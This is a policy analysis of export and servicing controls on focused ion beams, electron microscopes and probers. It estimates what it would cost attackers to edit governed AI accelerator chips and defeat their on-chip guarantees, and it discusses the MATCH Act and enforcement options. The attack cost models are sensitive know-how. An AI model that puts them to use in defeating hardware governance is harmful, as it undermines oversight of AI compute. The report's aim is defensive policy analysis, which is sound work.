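Britain then adopted the European numbering, and PL9013.a.3 became 3B503. Global Sanctions' *UK amends export control regulations* (2025) reports that the change took effect on 16 December 2025 and that the new entries keep the old PL numbers for reference. Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual use export control lists* explains that the government wanted to avoid differences between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, where the EU list applies. The European entry probably has the same seven limits, since it shares the code.

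The restrictions Britain introduced in PL9013 do not cover focused ion beams, nanoprobers for ordinary chips or laser probers, and the summaries of the EU's update do not mention them. Exporting an ion beam from Tescan or Zeiss to China therefore seems to need no licence under the new entries, though exporting a microscope from the same factory might.

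## Servicing, spare parts and software licences

Most of the rules described so far apply when an instrument is sold. China probably has a few hundred dual-beam systems already, and a ban on new ones would leave those running. But they all need parts and repairs, and foreign makers supply much of both. A government could therefore try to put these systems out of use over time by ordering the makers to withdraw support.

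### What wears out

Ion and electron sources wear out fastest. A gallium source slowly uses up its metal, and operators can revive a fading one by heating it, but not indefinitely. High-resolution SEMs use a heated tungsten tip that laboratories leave on day and night, because switching it on and off shortens its life. The ion beam also erodes the apertures, the small holes that set its width. The figures below are rough and vary with the model and how heavily the laboratory uses it.

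| Part | Instrument | Typical life | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten filament | Basic SEM | About 100 hours | The user |
| Heated tungsten tip | High-resolution SEM, dual-beam system | One to three years of continuous running | A trained engineer |
| Gallium source | FIB | 1,000 hours or more | An engineer or trained user |
| Apertures | FIB | Months to a couple of years | An engineer or trained user |
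| High-vacuum pump | All of these | Several years between overhauls | The pump's maker or a vacuum workshop |
| Probe needles | Nanoprober | Days of use | The user |

None of these parts would be hard to stockpile. Ten thousand one-hour edits would use about ten gallium sources, and if a hundred instruments shared the work, most would not need a new source. Petrie's design would use about five sources per chip, but the tool-hours would make that attack impractical long before the supply of sources did.

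Faults in circuit boards, high-voltage supplies and stage motors are harder to prepare for, because they are unpredictable and the parts often fit only one model. T-invariant, a Russian science news outlet, reports that scientific instruments have generally become more reliable since about the 1990s but harder to repair, and that highly specialised engineers maintain the expensive ones. A laboratory with several identical machines can take parts from one to keep the others running, which a university with a single machine can't do.

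Maintenance is a burden even with the maker's full support. In June 2026 the University of Minnesota announced in *The UIC is Phasing Out Electron Microscopy Services* that its imaging centre would stop offering electron microscopy, partly because of rising maintenance costs. A state laboratory with a secret project would be less sensitive to cost.

### Software and remote diagnosis

A modern microscope cannot work without its control software, which sets the lenses, moves the stage and builds the image. The software normally runs on a computer beside the instrument and keeps working after updates end. Problems are more likely when that computer breaks, because the software may need a new licence key or may not run on a current operating system. Laboratories can sometimes write their own replacement software, as the University of Queensland researchers did for their converted pattern writer.

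Makers often license advanced functions separately, including automated slice cutting and navigation by layout file. Lacking these functions would seriously hamper a factory that analyses thousands of failures a year, but a skilled operator attacking a few chips could do most of the work by hand.

Chip-design software is easier to cut off, because customers commonly license it for a fixed term. In May 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of such software to China. Siemens, which also sells the diagnosis software that failure analysts use, restricted its Chinese customers' access, then restored it in July when the department dropped the requirement. So a government can cut off software quickly if the supplier controls access to it. But diagnosis software needs the chip's design files and test results, so losing it would hurt Chinese chip companies more than it would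 hurt a laboratory attacking somebody else's chip.

Makers can also connect to many instruments over the internet to read their logs and diagnose faults. According to press reports in 2024, ASML could remotely disable its most advanced lithography machines in Taiwan if China invaded. No microscope or ion-beam instrument is publicly known to have a comparable function. A state laboratory opening foreign chips would probably keep its instruments offline, so such a function would not work on them.

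### Russian laboratories

Western makers largely stopped selling and servicing instruments in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so Russia should be the best test of how long microscopes last without manufacturer support. However, public data on how many have failed, and how soon, is hard to find.

Arshin, the Russian state's register of checks on measuring instruments, could help estimate which instruments still work. DeepState's *Arshin Register*, a study by a Ukrainian group best known for mapping the war, uses it to trace Western equipment in Russia, including electron microscopes. A recent check suggests that an instrument still works. The lack of a recent check is weaker evidence that it has failed, because a laboratory may not need an official check for its work.

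The European Union had stated that the milder sanctions of 2014 should not affect exports of dual-use goods for non-military use. But Russian scientists told The Moscow Times (2015) that many Western companies had stopped supplying them altogether for fear of penalties. Some companies said they no longer had staff in Russia to service equipment. Chemistry World's *Sanctions hampering imports of research equipment and damaging country’s science base*, which seems to date from the same period, reported that the Russian Academy of Sciences had warned that many universities and institutes could run short of research equipment by the end of the year.

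These warnings and complaints don't show how many machines broke down, but they suggest that companies may withdraw further than the law requires. That would make a service ban more effective but harder to confine to the intended laboratories.

Russian laboratories had some substitutes for Western suppliers after 2022. In spring 2022 the government legalised parallel imports, which are goods brought in without the maker's consent, and microscope parts can enter the country that way. Chinese companies sell SEMs, and some engineers who once worked for Western makers or their dealers presumably still do repairs. China would start from a much stronger position because it has its own microscope industry and many more instruments to take parts from.

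### The withdrawal from Chinese factories in 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted which goods could go to China and also began requiring American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production there. The rule covered servicing, and it applied even to equipment that was not under American jurisdiction. Within about a week, KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials had pulled staff out of the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

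The factories kept running. SMIC was making 7 nm chips for Huawei in 2023, and that October TechInsights reported finding the densest flash memory chip yet seen in a commercial product, made by YMTC. Both companies had experienced engineers and could still get some help from non-American ones. They may have developed those chips largely on machines that suppliers had installed and tuned before the withdrawal, so the longer-term damage could be greater than these early results suggest. The United States also softened the rule in 2023 by exempting Americans who worked for companies based in allied countries.

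The rule depended on what a factory made, so it probably kept American engineers away from ion beams and microscopes in SMIC's advanced factories, but it did not stop them from repairing the same models at a university.

### Repairs under the 2024 rule

The September 2024 rule that restricted chip-imaging SEMs is less strict about maintaining them. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the related software controls cover maintenance, but it kept several licence exceptions, including one for replacement parts and one for certain technology and software.

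Under the general terms of the first exception, an exporter can replace worn or defective parts in a lawfully exported machine, one for one. The exception does not cover upgrades, operating supplies or spares to keep on the shelf. An electron source might count as an operating supply, so the exception may not cover the part a microscope needs most often.

The other exception covers the minimum information a customer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair lawfully exported equipment. It also covers software updates that only correct errors. An American company can probably therefore repair a controlled microscope in China without applying for a licence, unless the customer is an advanced chip factory or faces another restriction.

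The parts may not need an exception. The title of 3B903 lists only SEM equipment, whereas the older entry for chipmaking equipment also lists specially designed components, so an electron source shipped by itself may fall outside 3B903. Parts for ion beams and laser probers are generally no more restricted than the instruments, which mostly need no licence for China unless the buyer or use raises concerns. To cut off servicing, a government would have to write new rules for nearly everything except the advanced factories.

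### The MATCH Act

Congress may write some of those rules soon. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would ban the sale and servicing of important chipmaking equipment throughout China, except in existing foreign-owned factories. It defines servicing to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on maintenance.

Lawmakers wrote the bill mainly with lithography in mind. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls before the Commerce Department had to apply American ones to their equipment. The Senate bill allows one extension of up to 90 days, and officials requesting it would have to explain what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

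The bill does not mention failure analysis. Its countrywide ban covers chipmaking equipment that already needs a licence for China, and everything in 3B993 unless officials remove it. A separate part applies to particular Chinese companies, including SMIC, Huawei, YMTC and all Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. For these companies, it covers any item that American rules can reach, which includes practically every modern microscope.

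| Instrument | Countrywide ban on sale and servicing | Ban at the listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography machine | Yes | Yes |
| SEM for inspecting wafers (3B993) | Yes, unless officials exempt it | Yes |
| SEM for imaging chips (3B903) | Probably, if it counts as chipmaking equipment | Yes |
| Circuit editor, laser prober | Only if officials add it | Yes |
| Ordinary laboratory SEM | No | Yes |

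The ban on listed companies also covers organisations that have joint research agreements with them. A university that works with Huawei could therefore lose servicing for a dual-beam system it uses to study steel. A state security laboratory with no such ties would keep its access, although an attack on a governed chip is more likely to happen there.

The bill would extend American controls only to countries that produce the important chipmaking equipment. If officials decided that microscopes did not count as such equipment, Czechia, a US ally, might fall outside the bill, and engineers from Brno could keep servicing microscopes at SMIC unless another rule stopped them.

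The House version is narrower. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Representative Baumgartner's office, describes a countrywide ban on sales but a ban on servicing only for the listed companies. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) gives lasers, optics and light sources for lithography as examples of important components, but not microscopes.

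The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In July lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence act, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach three such bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The MATCH Act is almost certainly one of them. It was not yet law on 5 December, and its final text could use either version of the servicing provisions.

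The Dutch government calls the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten will appeal directly to Congress. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, so the Netherlands has far more at stake in lithography than Czechia in microscopes.

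### How quickly a service ban would work

FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that lithography machines need constant attention from the engineers who build them, and that withdrawing this service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. That would be much faster than waiting for a ban on new sales to take effect.

Without vendor support, failure-analysis tools would probably stay usable for longer than lithography machines, or at least long enough for an attacker's purposes. A factory needs its lithography machines to print billions of precise features every day, and a small loss of accuracy ruins its yield. An attacker can accept a microscope that drifts and needs frequent adjustment. IOActive's attack on the RP2350, for example, needed only an old dual-beam system.

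If China had 500 dual-beam systems and could not replace any of them, and a quarter of the remaining ones broke beyond repair every year, it would still have about 120 after five years and 50 after eight. On-chip metering may take about eight years to come into wide use. Fifty instruments could make one edit on each of 10,000 chips in five working weeks, and a class-wide attack would need only a few instruments. The failure rate is a guess, and it is probably too high for a country that has its own microscope makers and could train repair engineers.

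A ban on servicing would affect the newest tools more than older ones, because there are few identical machines to take parts from and few engineers who understand them. Thermo Fisher's electron-beam prober is the best example, and refusing to service it would have much the same effect as refusing to supply it.

The main argument against a service ban is that it could help China learn to make the equipment. *Lithography War* (2026), by @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer who describes 30 years in the field, estimates that ASML would have to abandon about 350 machines in China, worth more than $25 billion. Chinese companies could then take them apart and study machine data that only ASML sees today. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has similarly argued that sales limits push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, though ASML has an obvious interest in the outcome. Abandoned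 microscopes would teach Chinese companies less, because several already make their own, but an abandoned circuit editor or electron-beam prober could be quite valuable to a competitor.

Service visits also give makers some idea of where their instruments are and how heavily customers use them. For example, an engineer might notice that a university's dual-beam system had moved to a state laboratory. Makers have little reason to report this to a government unless the law requires it, and a ban on servicing would end the visits. A government could instead allow servicing on condition that the maker confirmed the instrument's location and user each time. This would not catch a laboratory that did its own repairs, but it would give ordinary owners a reason to let the maker keep track of their instruments.

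## How much equipment controls could add to an attacker's cost

A control on failure-analysis tools can make each tool-hour more expensive or leave an attacker with fewer of them. How much that hurts depends on how many tool-hours the attack needs, and some chip designs would need thousands of times more than others. For an attacker who edits chips one at a time, the cost is roughly

total cost = D + N × (E × H × R + P + L)

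| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| D | Development, meaning the work of finding an edit that succeeds on sample chips | $5 million |
| N | Number of chips the attacker works on | 10,000 |
| E | Edits per chip | 1, 100 or 5,000 |
| H | Tool-hours per edit | 1 |
| R | Cost of one tool-hour | $350 |
| P | Preparation per chip, such as opening the package and thinning the silicon | $1,000 |
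| L | Expected loss per chip from edits that ruin it | Depends on E |

These values are illustrative. American universities charge companies roughly $350 an hour for a dual-beam system, but D and P are guesses. L is the price of a chip, say $25,000, times the chance that at least one edit fails. If each edit succeeds 99 per cent of the time and any failure ruins the chip, that chance is 1 − 0.99<sup>E</sup>. An instrument that runs day and night, with about a month off for maintenance, provides 8,000 tool-hours a year.

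### From one edit per chip to 5,000

| Edits per chip | Tool-hours | Tool-years | Machine time | Chips that still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.25 | $3.5 million | 99 per cent |
| 100 | 1 million | 125 | $350 million | 37 per cent |
| 5,000 | 50 million | 6,250 | $17.5 billion | Almost none |

With one edit per chip, the attack costs about $21 million, of which machine time is only a sixth. Preparation costs $10 million, development $5 million and ruined chips $2.5 million. The attacker pays about $2,100 per chip, or 8 per cent of the chip's price.

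With 100 edits, the total is about $520 million and fewer than 3,700 chips survive, so each working chip costs about $143,000. An attacker who wanted 10,000 working chips would have to start with about 27,300. Testing each chip after every cut would save more than a third of the machine time, because the attacker could stop work on ruined chips. But each test would probably require taking the accelerator out of the vacuum chamber and cooling it under load.

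An attacker would need about 5,000 edits per chip to disable half the blocks in Petrie's design, assuming one edit per block. At a 99 per cent success rate per edit, the attacker would have almost no chance of producing a working chip, whatever the budget. For half the chips to survive, no more than about one edit in 7,200 could fail. Editing alone would occupy about 2,100 instruments for three years, roughly the number of dual-beam systems that Thermo Fisher's customers have installed worldwide.

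### The range in which a control matters

If a control doubled the cost of a tool-hour to $700, the one-edit attack would cost $24.5 million instead of $21 million. The extra $350 per chip would hardly deter an attacker who wants to use a $25,000 chip. The cost of the 5,000-edit attack would rise from $18 billion to $35 billion, but it was already too expensive for anyone to try.

A control that halves the number of tools mainly delays the attacker. The delay is a matter of days if each chip needs one edit, but with 100 edits per chip, cutting a state's instruments from 100 to 50 would lengthen the work from 15 months to two and a half years. The longer delay matters more because accelerators go out of date. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an old generation stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one arrives.

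To show where a control could change the result, the table gives the most edits per chip that three kinds of attacker could make on 10,000 chips, counting only machine time. A company would not spend more on machine time than the chips are worth. The secret project that Petrie mainly designs against has about $1 billion. A state with 100 instruments might have three years before the chips are too old to be worth attacking.

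| Attacker | Limit | Edits per chip without a control | Edits per chip with a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $250 million, the price of the chips | 71 | 36 |
| Secret project | $1 billion | 286 | 143 |
| State with 100 instruments | Three years | 240 | 120 |

The control changes the result only if defeating the chip takes more edits than the number in the last column but no more than the number in the column before it. With these inputs, that means chips that need between a few dozen and a few hundred edits. A licence check with a single weak point needs far fewer, and Petrie's full design needs far more. A scaled-down version of his design, with a few hundred blocks, would fall within the range.

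The chip's designer can get the same effect as the control by adding security blocks. Raising the number of edits from 120 to 240 would take about 240 more blocks of Petrie's size, or roughly 10 million transistors on a chip that has 80 billion. Even if Ansari is right that such blocks are too small to resist other attacks, blocks ten times larger would add only about 0.1 per cent to the transistor count. That seems much easier than persuading several governments to halve the number of ion beams in China.

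The results depend heavily on how long each edit takes. If automation cut that time from an hour to six minutes, Petrie's design would need 5 million tool-hours instead of 50 million. A state could then finish in three years with about 210 instruments, so a control that halved its stock would prevent it from finishing in that time if it had started with between about 210 and 420. The operator or the software would still have to achieve the failure rate of one in 7,200.

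An attacker may also have too few skilled operators to use all its instruments. One person works perhaps 1,800 hours a year, so running an instrument for 8,000 hours a year takes four or five operators. If a state had 100 instruments but only 200 people who could make the edit, those people could work 360,000 hours a year, enough to run 45 instruments. Taking away half the state's instruments would then not reduce the amount of editing it could do.

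The hourly rate also matters less to a state than to a customer. A $1 million instrument that runs 8,000 hours a year for five years costs $25 an hour, plus upkeep and staff. If a sales ban forced the state to pay a smuggler twice the price, that would add another $25 an hour. The number of working instruments matters more to a state, and a sales ban doesn't immediately reduce it.

If chips are in tamper-resistant enclosures, the attacker's cost also depends on how many enclosures have to be opened. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find it difficult to estimate the extra cost per device. That cost is everything inside the brackets of the formula, so the uncertainty is large. They point out that a bigger enclosure is quicker to develop but gives an attacker access to several chips at once. If each enclosure covered a whole rack of 72 accelerators,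 reaching 10,000 chips would take only 139 openings. Getting through an enclosure the size of a single chip would probably require a tool like a focused ion beam, so controls on ion beams would be more useful with that design.

### When one laboratory is enough

The cost of a class-wide attack is the cost of developing it, however many chips it is used on. Suppose a laboratory uses 2,000 tool-hours, destroys 20 chips and employs five specialists for two years at $200,000 each a year. Machine time would cost $700,000, chips $500,000 and people $2 million, for a total of $3.2 million. Doubling the price of a tool-hour would raise the total to $3.9 million. Even a tenfold increase would raise it only to $9.5 million, or less than $1,000 per chip if the attack were used on 10,000 chips.

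Halving the number of instruments would not delay this attack, because one instrument can provide 2,000 hours in three months. A control would stop the attack only if it left the attacker without a single working laboratory, and China probably has several hundred dual-beam systems.

Chip designers can raise an attacker's cost more than export officials can. Petrie suggests producing several physical layouts from the same logic, so that a map of one version would not show where the wires are on another. If a manufacturer shipped ten layouts, the attacker might have to pay up to ten times as much to map them all, although the later ones would probably go faster. A flaw in the logic would still be in all ten.

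An attacker can get some class-wide secrets without any instruments. Petrie and Aarne's report suggests having an enclosure destroy the key to firmware the accelerator needs to run. They note that a state would need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock all its devices, and that one employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Equipment controls also wouldn't matter if an attacker found a cheaper route than opening the chip, and an expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical Access Control Raises New Security Concerns* put the cost of one attack at $100 to $200, down from $5,000.

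### Four candidate controls

| Control | What it affects | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for FIBs and dual-beam systems generally | Future purchases | Instruments already in China, and Chinese-made ones |
| Limits on servicing | The number of instruments that keep working | Local engineers and unauthorised parts |
| Screening at shared facilities | Hired tool-hours | Several facilities at once, or a laboratory in China |
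| Licences for the newest tools only | Development cost on chips with backside power | Older methods that destroy the chip |

A general restriction on ion beams would work slowly. If laboratories retire a tenth of their instruments every year, the stock takes six to seven years to halve, even with no replacements from Chinese makers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones, counting from when manufacturers start work on them. A ban now might therefore have its full effect at about the time these chips displace older ones, but only if China failed to make its own dual-beam systems in the meantime.

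Officials would also have to decide which ion-beam systems to control. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, argue that the United States and its allies should define controlled lithography machines by what they can do, and deny export licenses for all of China by default. Defining controls by capability makes sense for lithography, where the most capable machines are also the most useful to a chip factory. It is harder for ion beams, because the general-purpose systems that universities use on steel and ceramics could probably also edit an accelerator's wider wires.

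A service ban affects instruments already in use, so it could work sooner. If it raised the share lost each year from 10 to 25 per cent, the stock would halve in about two and a half years. But a ban on foreign service companies may not achieve that. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* doubts some experts' prediction that lithography and etching machines in Chinese factories would stop within a year without their makers' support. The engineers who repair them are mostly Chinese people whom ASML and Tokyo Electron hired locally, and many work for subcontractors. They would still be in China after their employers left, and could charge more. ChinaTalk expects parts to be a bigger problem, although unauthorised suppliers are common in the industry. Microscope makers probably rely on local engineers too. If losses rose only to 15 per cent a year, the stock would take more than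 four years to halve.

Screening at shared facilities is cheap and could start within months, but it would be useful mainly against attackers who have no laboratory of their own. Those attackers could also avoid notice by dividing their work among facilities. A customer who booked 2,000 hours in one laboratory would attract attention, but 400 hours in each of five might look like an ordinary research project. Ansari describes a similar problem with identity checks by cloud companies, where a customer whom one provider turns away can split the work among several. He cites a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set levels. Facilities could do the same with tool-hours.

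Checking the sample would probably work better than counting hours. A facility could ask for the manufacturer's written consent before anyone cuts into an AI accelerator. Chip companies that send out their own products for failure analysis could provide it easily, and most university users never bring in an accelerator. Firms that lawfully take apart competitors' chips would need an exemption, so attackers would have a reason to pose as one of them.

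Requiring licences for only the newest tools would affect few customers. A possible test for choosing those tools comes from a letter, quoted in Business Standard (2026), in which members of the US Congress urged the administration to press allies for countrywide controls on "all equipment and subcomponents that China cannot produce indigenously". Among failure-analysis tools, this test would cover electron-beam probers, laser probers, dedicated nanoprobers and the best circuit editors. It would leave out ordinary SEMs, and dual-beam systems would be a matter of judgement.

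Electron-beam probers look like the best candidates for controls. Chinese factories don't yet make the chips with backside power that require them, so the probers' maker would lose few sales under a licence requirement. The requirement would raise development costs for an attacker who had to watch the chip run, but an attacker who only needed its layout could still strip it and photograph it with tools already in China.

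### Lost sales, harm to research and substitution

Governments have little experience of restricting failure-analysis tools, so most evidence on side effects comes from controls on chipmaking equipment. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, examines monthly trade in 32 categories of semiconductor goods from 2017 to August 2024. It compares trade under new American controls with trade in similar goods and to similar destinations that the controls did not affect.

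The controls cut American chip exports to China by 21 per cent, as intended, but American equipment exports showed no clear change. Other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66 per cent on average, worth about $11.5 billion a year, with increases of 139 per cent for the European Union and 65 per cent for Japan. The rise became visible after about eight months and lasted. Chinese buyers may have been stockpiling before allies tightened their own rules, in which case part of the increase is temporary.

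A unilateral American control on ion beams would probably have a similar result. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, estimates who would gain from chip controls by removing the United States from the market and scaling up every other country's share. The same method, applied to the $41 million of microscopes and parts that the United States sold directly to China in 2022, would give most of those sales to the Netherlands, Japan and Czechia. Thermo Fisher has factories in two of those three countries, so it might keep some of the sales that American factories lost. The control would then add almost nothing to an attacker's costs, at a small cost to the United States.

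Allies could prevent this by adopting the same control, but Washington may have trouble persuading them. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act at a meeting of trade ministers. Zeiss, speaking as a supplier to ASML, warned that the American measures would burden European companies disproportionately. Zeiss also makes ion-beam instruments. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

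ChinaTalk compares chip controls to a 1982 case in which the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk considers the comparison imperfect, because Europeans saw the pipeline as a matter of national security, while chip controls mostly threaten the income of particular companies. Microscopes matter even less to most governments, with the exception of Czechia's, so most might agree more readily to controls on them.

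A general restriction on ion beams would do the most harm to ordinary research. Universities are the main users of many of these instruments, and a Chinese materials scientist who could no longer get one would have less to offer foreign colleagues. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared patent applications before and after American technology restrictions. In the affected fields, American applications in China fell by 12 to 90 per cent relative to those from other countries. Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9 to 40 per cent relative to those at European and international patent offices. Patents are only a rough measure of shared knowledge, and a rule on one type of instrument would do less damage than the broad restrictions in that study.

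Controls also give Chinese toolmakers customers who used to prefer foreign machines. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese companies supplied 10 to 15 per cent of China's chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened. Their share rose quickly between 2024 and 2025, from 25 to 35 per cent. CSIS thinks these sales were probably mostly for older processes, and accepts that the controls have kept Chinese factories from getting far past 7 nm. Chinese companies already sell SEMs and at least one dual-beam system, so they could probably replace restricted foreign machines in those markets sooner than in lithography.

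Some of the demand would first go to other foreign companies. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* describes Chinese factories replacing American toolmakers with domestic and third-country suppliers because they no longer trusted American companies to keep supplying them. An ion-beam control could have this effect even on instruments it did not cover, since a laboratory worried about further controls might buy a Hitachi or CIQTEK microscope instead of one from Thermo Fisher.

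Equipment controls are justified only if the delay they cause is worth their cost. A general control on ion beams would probably delay a large per-chip attack by a year or two if each chip needed about a hundred edits, but it would not delay a class-wide attack. It would also put much of the trade in these instruments at risk. Restricting electron-beam probers and asking for consent before cutting an accelerator would achieve less overall but cost very little.

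### Replies to the four views

The argument that anyone can hire the tools is strong for chips with one weak point. With the illustrative values, a single edit costs $1,600 per chip once the attacker has developed it, which is close to the $1,000 estimate. But 100 edits would cost $35,000 in machine time alone, more than the chip costs. The low price of one edit is therefore a poor guide to the cost of attacking a chip that needs many, and designers can choose to make chips of either kind.

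Ansari's claim that a state lacks the resources to edit thousands of chips individually is much too optimistic for a chip that needs only one edit. Editing ten thousand such chips would take 1.25 tool-years, which a state with a few dozen instruments could fit into a few weeks. The claim holds if every chip needs hundreds of edits, so it would be safer to treat it as a requirement for designers to meet than as a fact about attackers. His argument for inspections holds either way, because a bulk attack leaves marks on thousands of chips.

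The Bureau of Industry and Security has reason to restrict some tools, but it began with chip-imaging microscopes, and restricting those adds little to an attacker's cost. They are used mostly in the development stage, where people cost more than machines and one instrument is enough. Controls that affected chip editing would do more against bulk attacks, and controls on electron-beam probers would do more against attackers who need to observe a new chip while it runs.

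Restrictions on SEMs and general-purpose ion beams would probably come too late, as critics expect. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes more broadly that export controls have historically had limited long-run success in stopping technology from spreading. Controls might not need to work in the long run to protect governed chips, because each generation is valuable for only about three years, but the delay has to fall in the years when those chips are in use. For electron-beam probers, restricting sales early is probably better than restricting them late. Early restrictions would give Chinese companies time to build their own probers, but they would still have to develop them, whereas Chinese laboratories that bought probers before a late restriction could keep using them without further permission.
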